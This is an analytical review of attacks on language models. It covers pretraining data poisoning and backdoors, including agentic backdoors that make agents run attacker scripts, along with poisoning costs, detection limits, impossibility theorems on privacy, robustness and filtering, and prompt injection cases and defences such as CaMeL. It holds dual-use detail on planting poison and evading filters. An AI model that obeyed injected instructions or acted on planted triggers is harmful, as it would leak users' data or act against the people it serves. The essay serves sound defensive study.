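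A 13-billion-parameter model is small by 2026 standards, and writing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reasonably concludes that the result makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

Developers also train a model further before releasing it. Souly and colleagues imitated this step by teaching their language-switching models to answer German questions in English. The backdoor almost disappeared from Pythia, and 100 such examples cut its success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. But this training directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer can do that only if safety training already covers the behaviour or someone has found the backdoor.

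The main 2026 follow-up tested a more harmful behaviour on smaller models, using a backdoor that made an agent download and run a script of the attacker's choosing. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the finished agent issued the malicious command on 13.1% of triggered prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. The 4-billion-parameter model's rate was 92.0% after the first of the three clean training stages and 92.7% after the last. Without the trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they scored as well on ordinary tasks as unpoisoned ones.

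The 92.7% is the share of prompts for which the agent issued the command in at least one of 32 tries. A success rate of about 8% per try would be enough to produce it. That rate would still be serious for an agent that encounters the trigger many times.

The poison in this experiment also came to about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut it to 2,500 in a single run, the success rate fell to 1.4%. That run used a rare string as its trigger, which an attacker would have to place in front of the agent. The rare string had averaged only 10.5% even with the full 0.1% of poison. The 92.7% success rate came from a trigger made of ordinary text that can appear in a user's own request, and nobody tested that trigger with less poison.

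The 2,500 documents were short, totalling about 500,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Roughly the same amount of text planted a reliable gibberish backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment but only a very weak harmful one here. The behaviours, the triggers and the later training all differed, so we can't tell from this comparison which of them made the harmful backdoor harder to plant. It does suggest that the figure of 250 documents applies to one simple backdoor and that other backdoors will take different numbers.

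*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports much less persistence. The researchers planted a preference for one company over a rival, with no trigger, in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the largest model favoured the chosen company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did, but clean fine-tuning cut the gap to 2.6 points. Fine-tuning removed more of the effect from the larger models in this study, with the two largest keeping less than 15% of it and the smallest about 40%.

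The two results may be compatible. Fine-tuning changes everyday answers, where a preference shows up, but clean fine-tuning rarely changes how a model responds to a trigger. Nobody has tested this explanation on the same models.

### What does access to the training data cost?

In all these experiments, the researchers put the poison into the training data themselves. An outside attacker first has to get it there, and people often quote a price of $60 for this.

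The $60 figure comes from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, in which Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated the cost of controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, roughly 41,000 or 75,000 images respectively. These public datasets consist of image links and captions, and some of the links point to domains whose registration has lapsed. At 2023 prices, $60 would register enough of those domains for a year. The buyer would control what people download from them afterwards, but could not change copies people already hold.

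Carlini and colleagues bought a few of the domains listed in each of ten datasets. They served no images from these domains, but counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. They then replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on that copy. The model gave a targeted image the attacker's label 60% of the time. Buying the domains that hosted the replaced images would have cost up to $1,000 in total.

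Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, who then added cryptographic hashes, fingerprints that change if a file changes at all, to six datasets. A downloader who checks the hashes is safe from this attack but loses a lot of good data, because websites often resize and re-encode images. In one older dataset, 2.9 million images were still online but only 1.1 million matched their originals.

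Wikipedia has a similar weakness because developers train on its periodic snapshots. Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could have put malicious text into the snapshots of 6.5% of English articles before volunteers reverted it. Their estimate doesn't account for edit limits and bans, which would lower the figure.

Most pretraining text comes from the wider web, where an attacker can't know which pages a developer will use. Graf and colleagues estimated the odds that a comment posted under an ordinary web page would reach the training data. In a sample of archived pages, 3.4% had comments. When they replaced these comments with planted text, 71.9% of it survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of what remained passed the filters of an open training dataset. Together, these rates imply that 0.13% of attempts, or about one in 750, would succeed. To place 250 documents,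 an attacker would need between 100,000 and a million attempts, which automated posting could achieve.

This estimate may be too favourable to the attacker. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live websites, so they couldn't measure how much the sites' spam protection would block. Their comments also averaged 37.5 words, while a poisoned document in Souly and colleagues' experiment was more than 30 times as long. That experiment doesn't show that 250 comment-length texts would be enough.

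Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already used their domain attack and found none. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, report a real case that used a different method. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text, and users could then get past the model's refusals. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote, which is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. If the account is accurate, one person without inside access poisoned a widely used model.

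### Can software find the poison first?

Developers already filter pretraining data automatically, but mostly for quality. Graf and colleagues used filters that check features such as length, repetition and language, followed by a classifier that scores how well written each page is. This process kept 5.5% of pages with planted comments and 7.2% of pages with their original comments, too small a difference for it to catch an attacker. *TraceGuard* (2026) points out that, for image datasets, measuring quality is different from measuring malicious influence.

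Other methods look for poisoned examples directly. Some flag text to which a language model assigns a low probability. Others group examples by the internal activity they cause in a model, on the theory that poisoned examples will cluster together. A language model can also be used to check whether each example belongs in the training data.

How well detection works depends on what the poisoned documents look like. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2025) ran a standard quality classifier over poisoned documents they had made no effort to disguise, and it marked every one as low quality. An experiment in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones and applied three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge, but most configurations found no poison. The poisoned examples made up about 2% of the dataset, far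 more than the 0.1% or less in the backdoor experiments that trained models from scratch, but they read like ordinary maths exercises.

The gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiment would probably be among the easier kinds of poison to remove. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it, and when Graf and colleagues tried this, the gibberish attacks disappeared but about two-thirds of the planted claims survived. Hu and colleagues' results are also discouraging for filtering, because their poison worked much better as ordinary prose than as chat transcripts, which are easier to spot. With the stronger trigger, the transcripts reached only 3.2%.

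Small numbers make the search harder still. If a filter catches a share r of poisoned documents and 250 must get through, the attacker has to supply

250 / (1 − r)

documents. A filter that catches 99% raises the requirement to 25,000, and one that catches 99.9% raises it to 250,000. Banerjee and Aarne apply this to a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens. Even against the 99.9% filter, the attacker's documents would fill only about 0.0003% of the data, or 0.0004% at the average length Souly and colleagues used. Still, a filter that forces an attacker to plant a thousand times as many documents is well worth having, particularly if websites also limit automated posting.

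False positives limit what people can check by hand. If the 13-billion-parameter model's clean documents were as long as its poisoned ones, it trained on about 155 million of them. A detector that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would produce about 155,000 false alarms and catch at most 250 poisoned documents. A developer could delete everything flagged and lose only about 0.1% of the data. But if a detector has to flag a large part of the dataset to catch most of the poison, deleting what it flags damages the model.

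More thorough methods are expensive. One uses a generative model to clean each suspicious example, which is more practical for small, curated datasets than for whole pretraining collections, according to the survey *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025). Graf and colleagues suggest a cheaper approach based on where text comes from. Developers could strip out comments or filter them separately from the main page, and treat text that appears between two crawls of the same page as riskier.

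People who download a published model usually can't screen its training data. *ToxScreen* (2026) provides a set of poisoned models for testing methods that try to recover the trigger from the weights alone. For agents, Hu and colleagues think it is more practical to check each command before it runs, because the malicious command has to appear whatever the trigger was.

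## Can a model trained on everyone's data be both accurate and secure?

In *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) argue that developers can't make large models secure without losing a lot of accuracy. By "secure" they mean that the model doesn't reveal what any one person contributed to the training data, and that malicious contributors can't steer it. They base their argument on mathematical proofs, which can cover every training method, including those nobody has invented yet. Poisoning experiments show only what particular attacks do to particular models, so someone might still invent a training method that defeats those attacks.

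### Training as repeated averaging

Developers train language models on text from ordinary users, some of whom are malicious or fake, because users write far more than encyclopedias and books contain. El-Mhamdi and colleagues estimate that the English Wikipedia has about 4 billion words and all the world's books about 10 trillion. A billion people each writing a page a day would produce a hundred times as much text as those books within a decade. Social media conversations made up half of the training data for PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, and Wikipedia only 4%.

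These users finish the phrase "vaccines are" in different ways, and their style alone often identifies them. This variety makes it hard to tell an unusual but honest contributor from a malicious one. The model also has very many parameters (d), which lets it memorise much of what individuals wrote.

Training turns each user's text into a gradient, a list of d numbers giving the direction in which to change each parameter to fit that text better. The training software repeatedly averages these gradients and uses the result to update the model, so anyone who can distort the average can change what the model learns.

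El-Mhamdi and colleagues use a simple example to show that estimating a mean is a special case of learning. Suppose the model is a single point θ, each user n holds a point x_n, and training minimises the sum of the squared distances ‖θ − x_n‖². The solution is the mean of the users' points. A training method that is secure on every learning problem must therefore estimate means securely, so any limit on estimating means securely applies to it too.

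This step rules out a single guarantee that covers every learning problem, but language modelling is one problem with its own regularities, and it may be easier to secure than the worst case. El-Mhamdi and colleagues say only that secure training is "very unlikely to be easier" than securely estimating a mean.

The theorems about means also assume that malicious users can submit any numbers they like, whereas someone who poisons a web page can submit only text. But earlier work showed that poisoned data can do as much harm as false gradients in linear and logistic regression, two of the simplest kinds of model. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2024) reports that some attacks also carry over to more complex models.

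Attackers who send false gradients can still do more harm in one respect than those who poison data. In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) studied how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. When f of n contributors misbehave, poisoned data add an error proportional to f/(n − f), while false gradients add one proportional to the square root of that fraction, which is larger. The proof of this difference assumes a simple (convex) learning problem and at least a third of contributors misbehaving. For smaller shares, the square root is only an upper limit.

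### What privacy costs

Differential privacy is the standard mathematical definition of privacy for this kind of problem. It requires that removing one user's data hardly changes the result of a computation. Formally, a randomised method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every dataset x, every user n and every set S of possible results,

P[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(x without user n) ∈ S] + δ

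With ε = 0.1, one person's data can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%, plus the small allowance δ. Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy.

Suppose that N users each hold a vector (a list of d numbers) whose length is at most Δ. El-Mhamdi and colleagues adapt a 2017 theorem to show that, for any differentially private method of estimating the mean, some dataset exists on which

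mean squared error ≥ C × σ(ε, δ) × dΔ² / (N² (log 2d)⁴)

C is a constant, and σ is a factor that never falls when the privacy requirement gets stricter. Apart from these factors and the logarithm, the error grows at least as fast as dΔ²/N². This is roughly the error one would expect from adding noise to protect privacy. One user can shift the mean by about Δ/N in any direction. Hiding that shift takes noise of roughly that size in all d directions, and the squared noise adds up to dΔ²/N².

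If each number in a user's vector is around 1, Δ² is about d and the bound grows as d²/N². El-Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that an accurate private model must have far fewer parameters than users. A model with trillions of parameters can't meet that condition, since there are only about eight billion people.

But this conclusion depends on taking a squared error of about 1 as the limit of acceptable accuracy, even though the vectors have a squared length of about d. Relative to Δ², the bound is about d/N². For a trillion parameters and a billion users, that is one millionth, and the logarithmic factor makes it about 640,000 times smaller still. At these sizes, the theorem is far from ruling out accurate private methods.

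Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) at Google have since tried to build such a model. In *VaultGemma*, they trained a language model with a billion parameters entirely under differential privacy. At each step, the software limited how much any sequence of 1,024 tokens could contribute and then added random noise. This guarantees ε ≤ 2, so one sequence can raise the probability of a result by a factor of at most about 7.4, again apart from δ.

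To test for memorisation, Sinha and colleagues took about a million passages from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens of each and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found no exact or near copies. Every earlier Gemma model, trained without differential privacy, had produced some.

The loss of accuracy was large. VaultGemma correctly answered 11% of the general-knowledge questions in the TriviaQA test, compared with 40% for a non-private Gemma model of the same size. Sinha and colleagues judged VaultGemma to be about as useful overall as non-private models from about five years earlier.

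This supports El-Mhamdi and colleagues' view that privacy greatly reduces accuracy, but their bound doesn't explain the loss. VaultGemma's dataset had 13 trillion tokens, or about 13 billion sequences. If each sequence counts as a user, the model had more than ten times as many users as parameters, which comes close to meeting their condition. Much of the loss probably came from adding noise over 100,000 training steps, which their bound doesn't cover because it applies to a single average.

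VaultGemma's guarantee also covers sequences, while the theorem is about people. A document could appear in the training data up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. Adding up ε over seven copies gives 14, and e^14 is about 1.2 million, a bound too loose to guarantee much privacy. More careful calculations give lower figures, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that the protection still weakens quickly with repetition. They also point out that other people's data can expose a person. If parents discuss a child's illness in their emails, removing everything the child wrote won't keep the illness private.

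### One dataset, two explanations

For poisoning, suppose that f of the N users are malicious and nobody knows which. The task is to estimate the mean of the honest users' vectors, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a squared error at or below

f²Δ² / (2(N − f)²)

The proof needs only two groups of users. Take 1,000 users, one of them malicious. 999 users submit the value −Δ and one submits +Δ. There are at least two explanations:

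- The user at +Δ is malicious. All the honest users are then at −Δ, and their mean is −Δ.
- The user at +Δ is honest but unusual, and one of the 999 is malicious. The honest mean is then −Δ + 2Δ/999.

The method receives the same 1,000 values in both cases, so it has to give the same answer. The two possible means are 2Δ/999 apart, so any answer is at least Δ/999 away from one of them. In general, this minimum distance is fΔ/(N − f), and its square is twice the bound in the theorem.

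El-Mhamdi and colleagues apply this to a model with 10¹² parameters where one user in a thousand is malicious, again taking Δ² as about d. The formula gives a squared error of about 500,000. They report 10⁶, which matches a stronger version of the theorem that has no 2 in the denominator.

| Malicious users | Parameters (d) | Bound on squared error if Δ² = d | Bound relative to Δ² |
|---|---|---|---|
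| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁹ | 500 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10¹² | 500,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10¹² | 5,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |

### Half a million compared with what?

A squared error of 500,000 is less severe than it sounds, because it corresponds to a distance of about 700 and the users' vectors are up to a million long. As the table shows, the bound relative to Δ² doesn't grow with the number of parameters. The bound itself grows only because of the assumption that vectors with more entries have greater length.

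Ordinary averaging comes close to this bound. If no vector is longer than Δ, f malicious users can move the average by at most 2fΔ/N, which is within a factor of three of the bound when f is small. In effect, the theorem shows that malicious users' influence can be roughly proportional to their numbers, which is far less alarming than the figure of half a million suggests.

Even so, a small influence can change the result when users are almost evenly split. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 users are at −Δ and 500 are at +Δ. If the malicious user is among those at +Δ, the honest users' mean is −Δ/999. Otherwise it is +Δ/999. No method can determine which way the honest majority leans. The error is tiny compared with Δ but as large as the mean being estimated.

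Something similar may happen in high dimensions. Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, studied linear and logistic regression in which honest data points in all directions equally. Honest contributions then mostly cancel out, and their normalised average shrinks roughly as 1/√D, where D is the number of parameters. Poisoned contributions don't have to cancel out. With H honest and P poisoned data points, Hoang proves that attackers can almost certainly make any model they choose a resting point of training once

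D ≥ 169 × H²/P²

If 1% of the data is poisoned, that takes about 1.7 million parameters. The result holds even with two standard defences, which replace the plain average with an average less affected by extreme values.

Hoang's result supports the claim that size itself can be a weakness better than the half-million figure does, but its conditions are narrow. A resting point is a model at which training would stop if it got there, so the result doesn't prove that training will get there. The main theorem also requires far more data points than parameters, and Hoang discusses neural networks only informally.

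### Where the worst case doesn't apply

In the two-group proof, honest users disagree as much as possible, and all along the same line. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that training can resist poisoning when honest users are alike, form a majority and each supply enough data. Privacy is also easier to protect then, because removing one of many similar users hardly changes the result. But the researchers consider such similarity unrealistic for language.

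This helps even when users differ. In *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023), the error depends on how much honest users differ, and a finer measure of those differences gave tighter limits on the error that matched experiments better. People who disagree about vaccines mostly agree about grammar and arithmetic, so a model may be much harder to poison on some subjects than on others.

The error also depends on the directions in which honest users differ. Boudou and colleagues describe averaging rules whose squared error is at most a constant times the honest users' variance in the direction where they differ most. In the two-group example, all the variance is in one direction. In an idealised case with a billion users and a trillion parameters, where honest users vary independently in every parameter, the best of these rules would have a squared error of around 1, compared with half a million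 in the worst case for the same Δ².

These rules have been hard to use in practice. According to *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025), developers can build robust averaging into ordinary training, but weaker rules have limits too loose to stop real attacks, and at least one strong rule is computationally intractable. In *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023) attacked rules whose theoretical error doesn't depend on the dimension d, and almost completely destroyed the models' performance.

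Curating the training data can also help, because it can reduce the number of malicious contributors and the differences among honest ones. Cutting the share of malicious users tenfold lowers the bound a hundredfold. El-Mhamdi and colleagues want better ways to certify contributors, such as proof that each account belongs to a different real person. But they expect a model trained only on high-quality data to perform much worse, because there isn't enough of it.

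By their own estimates, the shortage looks less severe. Ten trillion words of books is slightly more than the 11 trillion tokens that Vassilev and colleagues cite for a model with 520 billion parameters, because a word averages more than one token. El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply that many books contain propaganda or outdated medical advice. Certification wouldn't solve that problem, since a certified person can still write something false.

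### A theorem that favours size

In February 2026, a proof appeared that points the other way. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, studied in-context learning, in which a model picks up a new task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. An adversary shifts the tasks away from those the model expects, by a distance ρ. The theorem limits the worst-case error:

worst-case error ≤ ordinary error + C₁ρ√(k/m) + C₂ρ²/√n + a term of order 1/n

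Here k is the number of input features, n is the number of examples and m is the size of each attention head, a component that relates parts of the input to one another. A larger m shrinks the second term, so the shift that the model is guaranteed to tolerate grows at least as fast as √m, which means that quadrupling m at least doubles it.

The proof covers a single-layer model with simplified attention and random linear tasks. It also assumes that the model becomes less sensitive as m grows. The proof's prediction formula is ridge regression, a standard statistical method, and m doesn't appear in it. Much of the benefit of size therefore comes from the assumption.

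Zhang, Zhang and Liu also tested 21 real models with up to 7 billion parameters by mislabelling some of the examples in the prompt. With eight examples, the share of wrong labels that the Qwen2.5 chat models tolerated rose from 44% at 0.5 billion parameters to 59% at 3 billion. With four examples, however, the 3-billion-parameter model tolerated slightly more than the 7-billion one (60% against 57%). A model that learned only from the examples would follow the majority of the labels, so the models that tolerated more than half of the labels being wrong seem to have relied on what they already knew.

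This theorem is compatible with El-Mhamdi and colleagues' bounds, because it concerns unfamiliar tasks given to a trained model, while their bounds concern malicious training data and private information. A larger model could plausibly be better at handling unfamiliar tasks but worse at resisting malicious data and protecting private information.

### Can a cheap filter protect an expensive model?

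Developers often place a filter in front of a model to block harmful prompts. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that a filter much faster than the model cannot always recognise them. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a way to produce harmful prompts for it that no such filter can distinguish from the innocent ones.

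The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that are quick to create but take a known, long time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. Cryptographers widely believe they exist, but nobody has proved it. The theorem also assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals. Under these assumptions, a model can recover information from a prompt that a filter using less computation doesn't have time to find.

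Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) summarised the research as showing that such systems "can never be completely safe", but the theorem shows only that filtering fails for some model. Ball and colleagues admit that the model they construct behaves in a contrived way, but argue that one counterexample is enough because an outside body that can't inspect a model needs a filter that works on any model. This is a good argument for giving auditors access to the weights. It has less force for a developer who trained the model and can examine it.

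A second theorem covers filters that check the model's answers. Even a filter with more computing power than the model can fail if determining whether an answer is harmful takes more computing power than the filter has. This is less of a concern when the harm is obvious from reading the answer.

The published version of *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) concludes that filtering requires computing power comparable to the model's and access to its internals. The proof doesn't rule out a filter with both, but it doesn't show that one would work. The paper also says that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability. This doesn't follow, because a check that reads the model's internal activity can use computation the model has already done, so it might need very little extra.

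The theorem also doesn't cover defences that aren't filters. A developer can train the model itself to refuse, or limit what it can do. If an agent has no permission to send money, a harmful prompt that gets past the filter still can't make it send any.

### What can a developer learn from an impossibility theorem?

A large lower bound on error can show that a goal is unachievable, so developers can stop looking for a method that beats the bound under the same assumptions. A small bound doesn't show that a system is safe, because the actual error may be much larger. A backdoor planted with 250 documents barely changes a model's average behaviour, so a bound on the error of an average is little help in assessing that risk.

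The theorems also don't estimate how many people will attack a model or how much harm they would do. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call for a moratorium on rushed deployment and want regulators to presume that large models break the law until their developers show otherwise. There may be good reasons for both policies, but they depend on evidence about harms and benefits, which a bound on a mean doesn't provide.

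The theorems are most useful to a buyer for checking vendors' guarantees. If a vendor promises provable security, the buyer can ask which of the theorems' assumptions doesn't apply to the product. A promise to resist a fixed share of malicious contributors without losing accuracy, whatever data people supply, conflicts with the poisoning bound, though a narrower promise about data from certified contributors may not.

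Developers can reduce Δ by limiting how much any one source can contribute, which reduces both the privacy bound and the poisoning bound. An attacker can respond by opening more accounts or registering more websites, so the limit helps against poisoning only if new identities are expensive to create.

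## Why can a web page or an email redirect an AI agent, and can design prevent it?

To poison a model, an attacker has to get text into its training data and wait for the developer to train on it. Prompt injection is easier because the attacker only has to put text where a finished model will read it while working for someone else, such as in a web page, an email or a shared document.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in their CV for the model to approve it. The recruiter sees an ordinary CV, but the model receives both instructions in the same prompt and may act on either.

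### Why the database fix doesn't carry over

Databases had a problem that looks similar. Websites built database commands by pasting in a visitor's text, and a visitor who typed the right characters could turn part of that text into a command. Programmers call this SQL injection, after the language of the commands. They fixed it with parameterised queries, in which the website first sends the command with a blank where the visitor's text will go. The database settles what the command will do before it receives the text, so it can treat the text only as a value.

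A language model has no separate input for text that it can treat only as data. It predicts the next token from all the tokens in the prompt, whoever wrote them. A developer can put markers around an email and train the model to ignore any instructions between them. This makes attacks harder, but the markers are also just tokens that influence the prediction, so they don't guarantee that the model will ignore the instructions. Nor can the developer stop the email from influencing the output if the task is to summarise it, because the summary has to depend on what the email says.

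David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. The argument is based on how current models work, so it doesn't rule out a future model with a real boundary between instructions and data. But it does give anyone deploying an agent now good reason to assume that some injections will succeed.

An agent redirected in this way is what security engineers have long called a "confused deputy", a program with special permissions that someone without those permissions tricks into using them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". Designers should therefore choose which tools to connect on the assumption that an injection could let an attacker do anything they could do with direct access to those tools.

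### Private data, untrusted text and the power to act

An injection does the most harm when an agent has access to private data, reads text that outsiders can write, and can send information or change things. An agent that reads strangers' emails can't leak private data if it has no access to any or no way to send it.

One design rule therefore allows an agent two of these three powers in a session and requires a person's approval before it uses the third. The rule is easy to check, but it restricts the products people most want. An email assistant needs all three powers, because it reads messages from outsiders, searches its user's mailbox and sends replies. Tools can also give an agent more power than their names suggest. A tool that only fetches web pages can also send data, because the request for a page can carry information to whoever runs the site.

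Withholding an agent's power to act also leaves one target, the user. A planted instruction can still change what the agent tells the user, who may act on it.

Browsers make exposure especially hard to limit. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, notes that any page, embedded document or advertisement may carry instructions, and that a browser agent can follow links, fill in forms and download files.

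### Attacks on deployed products

The best-known case in a deployed product is EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes it as an injection that could take data out of the system without the user doing anything. Ordinary phishing needs someone to click on a link or open a file, and companies train their staff not to, but that training doesn't help when the assistant reads the attacker's text.

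Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. One target was Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. Another was an agent's stored memory, where planted text can also affect later sessions.

Criminals have started to try indirect prompt injection too. The security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. A month later, Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. These reports are good evidence of intent but weaker evidence of harm, because hidden text does nothing until a susceptible agent with permission to make payments reads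 it.

### How often do attacks on current agents succeed?

Developers now publish success rates for injection tests. In the table, the figures for Claude Opus 5 and the other models in the Gray Swan test come from The Decoder. The figures for Opus 4.6 in coding and on a graphical interface come from VentureBeat, and the figure for GPT-6 Sol comes from Cross. The last three rows come from LivePI, a public benchmark whose May 2026 results appear in Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*.

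| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's test of injections in outside content | 2.87% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 5.5% |
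| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, within 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with added safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | LivePI | 10.7% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | LivePI | 27.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | LivePI | 29.6% |

Attack success rates have fallen during 2026. Anthropic says in its report on Opus 5 that the model's largest gain in agent safety over Opus 4.8 was in resisting prompt injection. But a rate of 2% or 3% is still high for an attack that takes almost no effort to repeat. If a planted page reached 10,000 agents and worked as often as the attacks on GPT-6 Sol did, it would redirect nearly 300 of them.

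A model's resistance to attack also depends on the setting. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, but on a graphical interface, an attacker who could keep trying usually succeeded. If every attempt had the same independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 86% of the time, yet even 200 attempts reached only 78.6%. The model must have resisted nearly every attempt in some test cases and failed quickly in others, and an attacker can look for the cases where it fails quickly.

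OpenAI's results show a similar gap between routes of attack. GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections, which arrive in the conversation itself, but only 97.13% of injections in outside content, the main concern for an agent that browses or reads email. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the same pattern for an earlier model.

Even with no successes in 129 scenarios, the true success rate for scenarios of that kind could still be about 2%. The larger uncertainty is whether an attacker would use scenarios of that kind at all. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned of an automatic safety check in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the attacks succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger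 then tried a targeted attack, which succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample. His attack made the agent's own ordinary steps lead to the harmful result, without any harmful instruction for the model to notice.

Security vendors, unlike developers, benefit when models look weak. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the vendor PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on the leading models of every provider. PromptArmor also says that no other known benchmark has recorded a success against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Even if FrontierBreach's success rates overstate the risk in ordinary use, one genuine success against Gemini is enough to show that the zeros on other benchmarks reflected the tests as well as the model.

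### Planning before reading

If some injections will always get through, a designer can make sure they reach a model with very little power. CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, splits the work between two models. One, the planner, receives the user's request and a description of the available tools, and writes a short program containing every step. It never receives an email or web page. The other, a quarantined model, reads the untrusted material and answers questions about it, but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from.

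Suppose a user asks such a system to summarise the landlord's latest email and send the summary to the user's partner.

1. The planner writes the program: fetch the landlord's latest email, have the quarantined model summarise it, look up the partner's address in the contacts, and send the summary there.
2. The interpreter fetches the email and labels it as untrusted. It also records who is allowed to read it.
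3. The quarantined model writes the summary. If someone has planted an instruction in the email to forward the user's bank statements, the model may believe it, but it has no tool for fetching or sending anything. The worst it can do is write a bad summary. The interpreter gives the summary the same labels as the email.
4. Before sending, the interpreter checks its policies. The address came from the user's own contacts, so it passes. The partner wasn't among the email's recipients, however, so a strict policy on who may read it would stop here and ask the user.

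*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the main guarantee control-flow integrity, a term from older software security. It means that the agent's choice and order of tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. The attacker can't add a step, however persuasive the planted text is, because the planner never reads it.

The attacker may still be able to change the data the steps use. If the user asks the agent to pay a plumber's emailed invoice, the plan rightly includes a payment, and the account number has to come from the email. Anyone who can alter the email can supply a different account number without adding any steps.

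CaMeL deals with this through policies that use information-flow control, in which each piece of data carries labels that the software checks before the data reaches a tool. One CaMeL policy, described in *CaMeLoT* (2026), lets the agent change a password only if the new password comes from a trusted source. CaMeLoT checks plans before they run, and in tests it could reproduce 22 of 28 CaMeL policies this way. Its results differed from CaMeL's mostly because of facts that exist only at run time, such as who can read a particular file.

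Such a policy suits passwords, which the user should choose anyway. For the invoice, it would block the task the user asked for, unless the system can check the account number against a trusted record or ask the user to confirm it.

### What can a designer prove?

Even defining a secure agent is difficult. Suppose a user wants an assistant to send their free times to anyone who asks for a meeting. A rule that strangers must never learn anything private would forbid this.

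Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, solves this by comparing the agent with an imaginary twin. The twin has the same plan and the same permission checks, but its model never obeys untrusted text. The agent counts as secure if

leaks of the agent ⊆ leaks of the twin

A leak here is a pair of secret values that the attacker can tell apart by watching what the agent sends. If an injection makes the assistant send out the calendar, the attacker learns only what a genuine meeting request would have revealed, so the agent passes. If another injection adds a password reset code to the reply, the agent fails, because no email could make the twin send that code.

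In another of Dongol's examples, Alice asks for a summary of an email, and her agent looks up her account number before reading the email. An injection then makes the agent send the number to the attacker through a web request. A fence prevents this: the software withdraws the web tool when the agent first reads untrusted text, and then refuses the injected request.

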